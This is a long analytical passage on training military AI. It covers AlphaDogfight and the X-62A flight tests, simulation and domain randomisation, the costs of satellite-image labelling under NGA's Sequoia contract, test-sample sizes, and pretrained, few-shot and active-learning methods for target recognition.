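Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe an agent that Lockheed Martin built for a DARPA competition. It set the controls of a simulated F-16 50 times a second. It damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose:

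damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

An agent that pointed its nose at random would have the opponent in that cone about once in 13,000 tries, so it would rarely earn a reward and would learn very slowly. Lockheed's developers therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps, such as getting behind the opponent, a method called reward shaping. Fighter pilots helped to design these rewards. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the organisers' account of the competition, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn that reward shaping can encourage unintended behaviour. It also limits what the agent can discover, because part of the solution comes from the developer. For their own agents, the organisers combined self-play with a curriculum, in which the agent starts with an easier task and moves closer to the real fight each time it wins often enough.

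Simulated fights cost far less than real ones. One of Lockheed's training runs included tens of thousands of fights, each up to five minutes long. Flying 30,000 five-minute fights for real would take two F-16s 2,500 hours each, or $125 million at an assumed $25,000 per flying hour. Lockheed's agents took up to a month to train on a rented computer with eight graphics processors. At an assumed $25 an hour, a full month would cost $18,000.

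### A 5–0 win with perfect information

Eight teams entered agents in the AlphaDogfight trials, which ended in August 2020. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) supplied the simulator. The winner, Heron Systems, was not a traditional Pentagon supplier. Its agent then fought an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", who flew in a virtual-reality headset, and it won all five fights. DeMay and colleagues attribute this to the agent's very accurate shooting, mostly in the first passes of each fight. Banger survived those passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring aggressively out of the plane of the fight.

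Heron's five straight wins would be compatible with a true win rate as low as 48% even if the fights were independent, which they may not have been, since all five were against the same pilot. But Lockheed's agent, which finished second, also beat a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, so Heron's result was probably not luck.

A larger reservation is that the agents had what DeMay and colleagues call "perfect state information". The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, without sensor noise. Banger's display gave him similar information, which made the contest fairer, but a real aircraft or its pilot has to estimate all of this from radar, cameras or eyesight.

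Small errors matter with such a narrow cone. Suppose an agent points its nose where it estimates the opponent to be, and the estimate has random vertical and horizontal errors. If each error has a standard deviation of half a degree, the opponent is inside the cone 86% of the time. At one degree this falls to 39%, and at two degrees to 12%.

Lockheed's developers ran into an even smaller error when they moved the agent to a computer with a different type of graphics processor. Its outputs changed by about one part in a million, probably because of rounding. The difference grew over thousands of decisions, turning some wins into losses and some losses into wins. The agent may have been just as good on average on either computer, but a developer could no longer predict the outcome of a particular fight by simulating it. The developers fixed this by training the agent on truncated numbers.

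### From the simulator to the X-62A

The competition was a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme to put such agents in real aircraft. In 2021 Johns Hopkins APL added missiles, safety considerations and fights with two aircraft on a side to the simulator. DARPA planned at the time to fly the agents on scaled-down aircraft and then on a jet trainer. Instead, it skipped the small aircraft and went straight to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), this saved a year or more.

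*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, explains that before each flight the teams ran their software in a purely simulated aircraft and then on real hardware connected to a simulation. During flights, safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent at any time.

DARPA's agents and those of the Air Force Research Laboratory shared the first 12 flights in December 2022, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). The opponents and weapons were still simulated. DARPA reported no major problems but noted "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it did not describe.

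DefenseScoop (2024) counts 21 ACE flights between then and September 2023. Over that period, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 4,800 per flight, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an official Air Force article. The simulator had not produced a finished product, but the number of changes is a poor measure of how wrong the simulator was, because some may have concerned safety limits or connections to the aircraft. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and reloaded it overnight for the next morning's flight. By contrast, Maven's engineers had a 90-day cycle, and even the emergency retraining for Ukraine had to wait for new images.

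In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights. The official accounts are evidence that the agent could fly safely near another aircraft, but they don't include the results, so they aren't evidence that it could beat a human pilot outside the simulator.

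### Real sensors and longer ranges

The flights closed the gap between simulated and real flying before the gap between simulated and real sensing. The test pilot's May 2025 paper notes that the X-62A did not yet have real-world sensors and had not faced uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin gave an agent live data from an infrared sensor and had it intercept a T-38 jet. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but not how many attempts failed. Infrared sensors are passive, so they measure a target's direction more directly than its distance, and the agent had much less information than AlphaDogfight's simulator had supplied.

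The Air Force has also begun to fit ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets a pilot switch between human and AI control. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown one of them. A successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use these aircraft to test several agents together. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights as now routine and names combat beyond visual range as the next step. The Swedish manufacturer Saab has already flown a simulation-trained agent in such scenarios on its Gripen E fighter, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*, but the company gave no results.

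Beyond visual range, pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can't see. The outcome depends less on precise flying than on what each side can detect, what it hides and what it guesses about the other's plans. DARPA's programme manager, Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in those conditions.

### Why flight suits simulation

The physics of flight is well understood, so a simulator mostly needs measured values for a particular aircraft. In a level turn, for example,

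radius = v² / (g√(n² − 1))

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and n is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight. At 200 metres per second, a simulated F-16 that can reach n = 7 turns with a radius of 589 metres. If the real aircraft can reach only 6.5, its radius is 635 metres, and after half a circle it will be 93 metres wider than the agent planned. The agent can correct for some errors because it updates its controls so often, but it can't make the aircraft turn more tightly than its limit.

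Engineers can find this mistake in one flight by measuring the turn. They correct a single number, and every later simulated fight uses it. An official at the AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, called such flights critical for checking the difference between the simulator and reality. The programme still needed real data, but only a few dozen flights to check the simulator instead of thousands of recorded dogfights to train on.

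*BVR Sim* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much these aircraft-specific numbers matter. Researchers trained an agent only on a simulated F-16, then tested it in four other types of fighter against a fixed opponent. The agent chose the tactics, and a separate controller turned its choices into aircraft movements. The agent won 45.5% of its fights with a controller adjusted to each aircraft, but only 13.2% with the F-16's controller. The tactics therefore transferred fairly well once engineers had adapted the controller. The test took place entirely in simulation, and the researchers could recover only summary results from an archived experiment, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

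### Varying the simulator on purpose

When engineers can't measure a value exactly, they can train the agent on a range of values. This is called domain randomisation. Before each simulated fight, the simulator draws new values for uncertain conditions, such as the aircraft's weight, the wind, the delay in the controls and the noise in the sensors. Training then looks for the policy π, the agent's rule for choosing actions, that maximises

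average over ξ of J(π, ξ)

where ξ is one set of conditions and J is the total reward the agent earns under them. If the real conditions fall within the range, they are in effect one more variation of something the agent has practised. The official accounts of the X-62A flights don't say whether its agents trained this way.

The ranges have to be fairly wide. Suppose there are ten uncertain conditions, and each has an independent 95% chance of falling within the range engineers chose. The chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For that chance to reach 95%, each range would need a 99.5% chance of containing the true value. But an agent that trains on very wide ranges may become too cautious. If it must fly safely with the weakest plausible engine, it may not use all the thrust of a good one, unless it can work out during the flight which engine it has.

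Domain randomisation also varies only the conditions that someone has listed. It can prepare an agent for an unusually strong wind, but if nobody has listed ice on a sensor, the agent won't encounter it, however many simulated fights it flies.

Developers can do the same for pictures by rendering vehicles in different light and weather and from different camera angles. The army in the first section, with 9,800 desert images and 200 of snow, could render thousands of tanks in snow. Light follows known physical laws, as flight does, but a realistic picture also depends on mud, tracks, branches and many other details that are tedious to model. If the rendered snow is too clean, the classifier may learn to rely on clean snow.

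The army could then use the 200 real snow images to check the synthetic ones. It could train one classifier on real images, one on synthetic images and one on both, and test all three on the same 100 real snow images, which must be kept out of training. At 80% accuracy the standard error would be four percentage points, so the test could detect a large benefit but would probably miss a small one. The results would also apply only to the kind of snow in those 100 images.

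### Simulated enemies

An enemy's behaviour is much harder to check than a turn radius. For dogfights, developers can at least train an agent against many different opponents. Lockheed's agent trained against copies of itself and 30 other opponents, some of which imitated rival teams' agents, and the training program chose the hardest opponents more often. The agent still lost the final to Heron's by 16 kills to 4. Heron may have built a better agent, but practising against imitations did not make up the difference. Similarly, KataGo's huge number of practice games left out a tactic involving rings of stones that a deliberate search later found.

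Designers of simulators for higher command have to invent far more of the enemy's behaviour. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, acknowledge that synthetic data is the only realistic way to train AI for large future wars, since no records of them exist and past wars may be of little use. But they argue that the designers' assumptions about how an enemy will fight become fixed in the data. If the enemy then does something new, the AI will mistake it for something familiar.

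Suppose a plan succeeds 80% of the time if the enemy retreats and 20% of the time if he counterattacks. If the simulator's designers assume he retreats 90% of the time, it will estimate a 74% chance of success. If he would actually retreat only 30% of the time, the true chance is 38%. Running a million simulated battles would reduce the statistical error on the 74% to less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it wouldn't show how often he retreats. The assumption about retreat is also harder to test than the turn radius, because nobody can try the plan on the real enemy before the war.

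Simpson and colleagues argue that a detailed simulation is hard to validate and can make an agent reliable only in the narrow set of scenarios it includes, while a simple one leaves out details that may decide the outcome. They therefore want commanders to reserve AI for functions that are complicated but predictable, and to keep people in charge where a rare mistake could be catastrophic. Their argument is theoretical, without an experiment, and they may underestimate how useful a flawed simulation can be to a commander who treats its results as suggestions. But Vasankari reaches a compatible conclusion from research on reinforcement learning in defence, including naval tactics, where a lack of realistic simulators and operational data makes it hard to transfer agents to the real world.

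### Planning a route through air defences

Mission planning has features of both problems. In the mission planning volume of RAND's series, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to route aircraft through simulated air defences. They compared this approach with operations research, the older practice of describing a problem mathematically and calculating the best solution.

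The AI typically did worse than a method that calculates the best route, which has an advantage when the map is complete and nothing moves. But the AI could respond better when a new threat appeared, since it can suggest a new route in seconds instead of minutes. At 900 kilometres per hour, an aircraft covers 75 kilometres in five minutes, which may take it well within range of a missile launcher that has just switched on its radar. Scholl and colleagues recommend using the agent's plan, reviewed by operators, for an immediate reaction while planners use the time gained to work out a better route with their usual methods.

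A simulator can calculate fairly well how far away a known radar can detect an aircraft, but not where the enemy will hide his launchers or when he will switch on his radars. Suppose that in training the radars always switch on when an aircraft is 100 kilometres away, but real crews wait until it is 30 kilometres away. The agent will have learned to rely on a warning that comes too late. Varying the distance in training would help with this delay, but not with a decoy transmitter placed to steer aircraft towards a silent launcher, unless the designers had thought of that too. A conventional planning program would choose an equally bad route if it made the same false assumptions about the enemy.

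## Satellite image labelling: what coverage costs

Simulated images are limited by what their designers know about the real thing, so armed forces also pay people to label real ones. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, took over Project Maven in 2022 and buys labels for it. NGA officials call its current labelling contract, Sequoia, the largest in the US government, and reports in 2024 put it at about $700 million. That sum is the most NGA may order, and what it actually spends can be much less.

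### What NGA is buying

In September 2024, NGA invited bids for a contract worth "up to" $708 million over as many as seven years (NGA 2024). It wanted labels for Maven's image software, which detects, classifies and tracks objects, and for language software, analytic models and programs that automate office work. NGA's *Contract Announcements* records that Enabled Intelligence, whose collection of Ukrainian drone footage was mentioned earlier, won the contract on 25 September 2025, with a ceiling of $708.3 million. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* lists BAE Systems and the satellite company Vantor among Enabled Intelligence's partners.

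Under this type of contract, NGA orders labels as it needs them, and the ceiling limits the total value of the orders. Its list of awards, which runs to January 2026, includes no orders under Sequoia. If NGA ordered the full amount over seven years, it would spend an average of $101 million a year. In July 2024 it paid Scale AI $24 million for a year of Maven labels, as a stopgap until a longer contract. Sequoia covers more programmes, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth in Maven's own labelling.

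Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026) reports that the company had 150 employees in Virginia by October 2026 and had added secure facilities. At an assumed $200,000 per employee, including overheads, these staff would cost $30 million a year, less than a third of the $101 million. This is only weak evidence that NGA is spending below the ceiling, because the company's partners also have staff and some of its own employees work for other customers.

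### From an image to a usable example

NGA's announcements give no price per label. They do give prices for several other things that a training collection requires.

| What NGA bought | Contract value | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia labels | Up to $708.3 million over up to seven years | Up to $101 million |
| Access to commercial satellite images | About $359 million over five years | $72 million |
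| Maven labels from Scale AI | $24 million for one year | $24 million |
| High-performance computing | $25.8 million over up to six years | $4.3 million |
| Research flights | Up to $10 million over five years | Up to $2 million |

Most of these contracts also serve purposes other than training. The platform for commercial images has more than 1.2 million users, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Books $70M NGA Contract for GEGD Pro GEOINT Platform*, so a developer who takes training images from it shares the cost with them. If the developer needs special flights, as the ATRNet-STAR radar team did, it has to pay the full cost itself.

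Old data also need cleaning. Breaking Defense's *AI’s Data Hunger Will Drive Intelligence Collection* reported in 2020 that American forces had recorded huge amounts of drone video and maintenance data for urgent operations, without a consistent format or a good catalogue, and that making them usable would have required a "massive and costly clean-up". Capt. Michael Kanaan, who headed an Air Force AI programme at MIT, doubted that this was worthwhile and preferred to change current work so that it produced usable data. Collecting usable data from the start is usually cheaper, as it would have been if Israeli analysts had saved rejected targets. But new data can't replace records of events that no longer happen, such as an opponent's last war.

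A Defense Intelligence Agency official quoted in the same article wanted to keep an unaltered "gold copy" of everything, because cleaning can remove a detail that later turns out to be useful. An agency that follows this advice has to store both the original and the cleaned version.

There is no published unit price, so the cost per example has to be estimated. The table below assumes labour costs of $60 an hour for annotators and $120 for engineers and senior analysts, including overheads.

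| Step | Assumption | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A share of imagery access or flights | $4 |
| Cleaning | One minute of an engineer's time | $2 |
| Labelling | Two annotators, five minutes each | $10 |
| Expert review | Ten minutes for one image in ten | $2 |
| Secure storage and handling | | $2 |
| Total | | $20 |

At these rates, labelling and reviewing an image costs $12, so Scale AI's $24 million would have paid for two million images. The true number of images could easily be ten times higher or lower, because an annotator can draw a box around one truck in seconds but may need hours to label a satellite picture of a busy port.

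### The yearly bill

Training data lose value, so a more useful figure than the purchase price is the cost of keeping a collection current:

yearly cost = examples needed × cost per example / shelf life in years

An army can estimate the shelf life as malware researchers do, by testing a model on progressively later data. The table uses the radar section's illustrative count of 2,073,600 combinations of vehicle, view and surroundings, or 1,440 if covering every pair of values is enough. Each image costs $20.

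| Collection | Images | Yearly cost, 6-month shelf life | Yearly cost, 2-year shelf life | Yearly cost, 10-year shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,440 conditions, 100 images each | 144,000 | $5.8 million | $1.4 million | $0.3 million |
| All conditions, one image each | 2,073,600 | $83 million | $21 million | $4.1 million |
| All conditions, 100 images each | 207 million | $8.3 billion | $2.1 billion | $415 million |

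If each collection had a two-year shelf life, the first would cost 6% of what NGA paid Scale AI for a year of labels, and the last would cost about 20 times Sequoia's average yearly ceiling. These costs are so far apart that even a tenfold error in the price per image matters less than whether the model can work in conditions that fall between those it has seen. The radar experiments suggest that it can across a few degrees of viewing angle but not across 45°, and often not from one kind of ground to another.

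Assuming a single shelf life for all the images also obscures which ones cost the most to keep current. Suppose that 80% of the 144,000 images show tank hulls and terrain, which stay useful for ten years, and 20% show camouflage and added armour, which go out of date in six months. Replacing the first group costs $230,000 a year and the second $1.15 million. The second group accounts for five sixths of the total, so an army could save a great deal by replacing only those images every six months.

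Automation may lower the price per image. ExecutiveBiz's *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* reports that in August Enabled Intelligence took on a subcontractor, Seekr, whose AI agents will speed up labelling and quality checks. Even if software did all the labelling and review for free, the assumed cost would fall only from $20 to $8. The software is also likely to do worst on unfamiliar equipment in unfamiliar surroundings, where the army most needs new labels.

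### How many tests are enough

Testing can cost more than training. Suppose an army wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails less than 1% of the time in a given condition. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of n independent trials without a failure would be

0.99ⁿ

This first drops below 5% at n = 299, so the model must get through 299 trials without a mistake. If it makes one, the army needs 473 trials in all. Testing 1,440 conditions requires at least 430,560 trials, and testing all 2,073,600 requires about 620 million. At $20 for each test image, the tests cost $8.6 million and $12.4 billion. The smaller test costs three times as much as the 144,000 training images for the same conditions.

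Even a good model that fails once in 1,000 trials has only a 74% chance of completing 299 without a failure, so it would miss the standard by chance in about 370 of the 1,440 conditions. A model that fails 1% of the time in every condition would still pass in about 70 of them by chance. The trials must also be independent, so 299 frames from one flight cannot count as 299 trials.

Enabled Intelligence's standard for its labels is 95% accuracy. If that means one label in 20 is wrong, a perfect model would appear to fail about 15 times in 299 trials, and its chance of appearing to pass them all would be about one in five million. Such labels may be good enough for training, but a test that relies on them can't demonstrate a failure rate below 1%. An expert could re-examine the 15 or so images on which the model and the label disagree at little cost. That would still miss the images on which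 both make the same mistake, and a model trained on the same company's labels may have learned to repeat some of its errors.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked in the Pentagon's AI office, write in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that the need for test data "can exceed what is feasible to collect". They propose that developers make an explicit claim about how a system will perform within a defined scope and collect evidence for that claim. Commanders would then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A narrower scope makes testing cheaper. For example, an army that will use a detector from only two of the six depression angles in the radar example has a third as many combinations to test.

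The army could also settle for a low average failure rate, which needs only 299 trials in total if it draws them at random from the conditions it expects. But a system with a low average can still fail completely in the one condition that an adaptive opponent chooses.

Kapusta and colleagues also want developers to retest a system periodically and after important events. If the army updated its model every 90 days, as the 18th Airborne Corps does, and tested each version on new images for 1,440 conditions, it would need 1.7 million test images a year, costing $34 million. Reusing the old images would be far cheaper, but developers who see which ones a model gets wrong may tune the next version to them, making the test less and less informative.

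### Limits that money does not remove

Secrecy restricts who can label the images. NGA posted its full request for Sequoia bids on a classified website, and annotators who handle classified images need clearances and secure rooms. A commercial developer can send street photographs to thousands of temporary workers, but NGA has to wait for annotators to pass security checks.

Experts are scarce for a related reason. Enabled Intelligence trains its annotators in geospatial work, but telling two versions of a missile launcher apart can take years of practice. If all 150 of its Virginia employees did nothing but label, with two people each spending five minutes on every image, they would complete 1.8 million images a year and take 115 years to finish the collection of 207 million. A larger budget could pay for more annotators, but training more analysts who know the launchers would still be slow.

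An opponent can keep a new vehicle under cover until a war starts, and spending more on labelling won't help if there are no images to label. Spies, parades and defectors may supply a few pictures or measurements from which engineers can build a simulated model, but the engineers will know least about the features the opponent has tried hardest to hide.

*Don't Neglect 'Small-Data' AI*, a 2023 opinion piece in Defense One, quotes the analyst Elsa Kania's warning that a comprehensive dataset on even one's own military is already hard to obtain. Different services keep records in different formats, and the people who understand an old database may have left. A Defense Intelligence Agency official said in 2020 that the agency had needed years and "a lot of back-end money" to set up proper data management, and that many people had not wanted to pay for such unexciting work.

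Labelling also can't make up for poor sensor data, because annotators can't mark an object, such as a mine, that the sensor doesn't resolve. Vasankari, a former naval officer, gives an example from sonar, which uses sound to form images underwater. In one of the studies behind the dissertation, image models failed on sonar data from coastal waters because the data were of poor quality.

Vasankari proposes treating data as an operational capability in its own right. This would mean connecting systems so that they can exchange data, putting people who understand data into policy posts as well as technical ones, and letting operators correct and label a system's output as they use it. Labelling during use could considerably reduce the cost of labels, since an analyst who rejects a false detection has already labelled it, though a navy would still have to fit better sonar.

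For allies who may not exchange their images, Vasankari suggests federated learning. Each country trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changed parameters, w. A central server then combines them, usually by weighting each country, k, by its number of examples:

shared model = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Each ally keeps its own images, which removes one obstacle to cooperation. Incompatible labels remain a problem, because the averaged model will be poor if one country labels a self-propelled gun as a tank and another as artillery. Weighting each ally's contribution by its number of images can also reproduce an imbalance. If one ally contributes 9,800 desert images and another contributes 200 from snow, the second gets 2% of the weight. If an enemy has penetrated an ally's network, that ally could also send back corrupted parameters, which would be harder to inspect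 than corrupted images.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Because labels are so expensive, an army may try to manage with fewer, most commonly through transfer learning. Developers take a model already trained on a large general collection and retrain it slightly on a small set of their own. If this reduces the number of examples by nine tenths, the yearly cost of training data also falls by nine tenths, but the number of trials stays at 299, as it would for any model.

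Much of the hope for such models comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures from the web and the text that accompanied them. Earlier image models had mostly learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They typically lost 12 percentage points on a new version of its test images, while CLIP models lost six. In a study from 2022, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated why. They used a measure called effective robustness:

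effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from the score on familiar ones

If ordinary models that score 75% on familiar images usually score 63% on the new ones, a model that also scores 75% on familiar images but 69% on the new ones has an effective robustness of six points.

The researchers tested several possible causes of CLIP's robustness separately. They trained a CLIP-style model on 463,622 photographs with captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. The captions gave the CLIP-style model no real advantage in robustness. Earlier experiments had shown that a larger sample from the same distribution raises accuracy but not effective robustness. CLIP's robustness came from the variety of its training pictures. Captions helped only indirectly, by letting developers use varied web pictures without labelling each one by hand.

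For an army with an archive of desert images, this implies that starting from a model trained on varied images should help more in a new climate than labelling more desert images. But the same paper cites research in which effective robustness fell almost steadily as developers retrained such models on a narrower collection. An army that retrains a web-trained model on its own desert images could therefore lose some of that robustness, so it should test the model in other terrain before and after retraining.

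### Whether web-scale models handle new conditions

Models like CLIP may succeed because they can handle unfamiliar pictures, or because they have already seen nearly every kind of picture in training. The web is full of blurred, noisy and snowy photographs, so these no longer count as unfamiliar conditions for models trained on it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online. They applied each at five strengths to pictures from 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and cars, and tested 58 models. The table shows the accuracy of one large web-trained model before and after further training on 336,000 distorted pictures, compared with 6% for random guessing.

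| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Shifted strips and colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes over the picture | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Picture redrawn in bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Picture rebuilt from small tiles of other pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Patches of other pictures stuck on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |

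A model that labelled clean pictures almost perfectly got three quarters of them wrong when stickers were added, so web-scale training had not made it robust to new conditions. Further training recovered much of the lost accuracy, which supports the view that collecting more data can fix the gaps. But software can add stickers to a photograph for almost nothing, while pictures of an opponent's new camouflage are expensive or impossible to get. The scores were also low partly because the researchers made the strongest distortions so severe that either people or an ordinary model could only guess.

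Li and colleagues also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, including the stickers, but people did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead in such tests, so a model's failure in unfamiliar conditions is now a weaker reason to use people instead.

However, the models and the people often made different mistakes. On a scale from 0 (two observers' errors coincide only by chance) to 1 (their errors always coincide), the models scored between 0 and 0.4 against people. This helps an army that has analysts check a model's detections, because the analysts will catch some errors that the model can't. It also means that the analysts can't predict where the model will fail from which pictures they find hard.

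*Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) tests models that accept both images and text on military vehicles, which are rare in most training collections. These models can name objects in varied conditions without training for the task, but the paper reports that they struggle to find where in a scene an object is. It therefore combines them with a separate detector that finds objects for the model to name. Errors from the two stages compound, so if the detector finds 80% of vehicles and the model names 80% of those correctly, the combination correctly identifies 64% of all the vehicles.

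Pretrained models have done well at identifying terrain in overhead images. *OVerSeeC* (2026) describes a system that uses a pretrained model to mark trees, grass, buildings, water and roads in satellite images, then plans routes from the result. In regions that looked different from their training data, conventional models with a fixed list of classes missed even classes they had learned, and planned routes across terrain they should have avoided. The pretrained system planned better routes. Its overlap scores were between 0.52 and 0.67. Overlap is the area that both the system's map and the correct map assign to a class, divided by the area that either map assigns to it. If the system marks 100 pixels as water, 100 are actually water, and 75 are both, the overlap is 75/125, or 0.6. That is accurate enough for choosing a route but too rough for choosing a target. Pretrained models may also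 do worse on Russian launchers, which are far less common on the web than roads and trees.

Choosing among pretrained models is also complicated. *RSPDBench* (2026) compares them on satellite images with realistic faults. Models that rank high on blurred or noisy images tend to rank low on images with faulty radiometric gain, which exaggerates or reduces differences in brightness. A buyer who tested only blur could choose one of the worse models for gain faults. Pre-training can also leave a model reliant on the background, as it did with the radar network SARATR-X.

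### Learning from a few examples

Few-shot learning is for cases where an army has only a handful of pictures of a new vehicle. In a common version, the system averages a pretrained model's features for each class, like the distance-based detector described earlier. It then assigns a new image, with features f, to the class whose average, μ, is nearest:

choose the class c with the smallest ‖f − μ_c‖²

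Adding a class takes seconds because nothing needs retraining. The method works only if the features separate the new vehicle from the old ones. Training on ATRNet-STAR's radar images, for instance, helped networks learn new vehicles from five pictures of each, but helped little with ships. The five pictures also have to be varied, because if they all come from one parade, their average will include clean paint, a straight road and a low sun.

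A small set of pictures is even less useful for testing. Suppose analysts have 20 independent pictures of the vehicle and use five for training. If the model labels the other 15 correctly, the army can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model fails less than 18% of the time. Few-shot learning can give an army a usable model in the first days of a war, but the army won't know how good the model is until it has many more pictures.

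### Choosing which images to label

An army with plenty of images but too few annotators can use its current model to help choose which images to label, a method called active learning. In the simplest version, the model scores every unlabelled image and annotators label the ones it is least certain about. Labelling an image that the model classifies as "tank" with 51% confidence and "truck" with 49% should improve the model more than labelling one it classifies as "tank" with 99%.

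The savings can be large when the useful pictures are rare. Suppose 1% of a million images show launchers in winter camouflage. Annotators who pick 10,000 images at random will find about 100 launchers. If they instead pick images the model is uncertain about, and 10% of those show launchers, they will find 1,000. Finding that many at random would take 100,000 images, so the army would pay $120,000 for labelling and review instead of $1.2 million. The tenfold improvement is an assumption, and the actual improvement depends on how well the model's uncertainty picks out the launchers.

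Labelling only the images a model is uncertain about can miss errors, because a model can be confident and wrong. In General Simpson's test, this method could have missed many of the program's errors. Developers can reduce the risk by also labelling some randomly chosen images and some whose features are far from anything in the training data.

They also need a separate random sample for testing, because a test made only of the images hardest for a model would understate its average performance. But a random sample contains few rare vehicles. If camouflaged launchers appear in 1% of images, finding the 299 needed for one test means labelling about 30,000 images.
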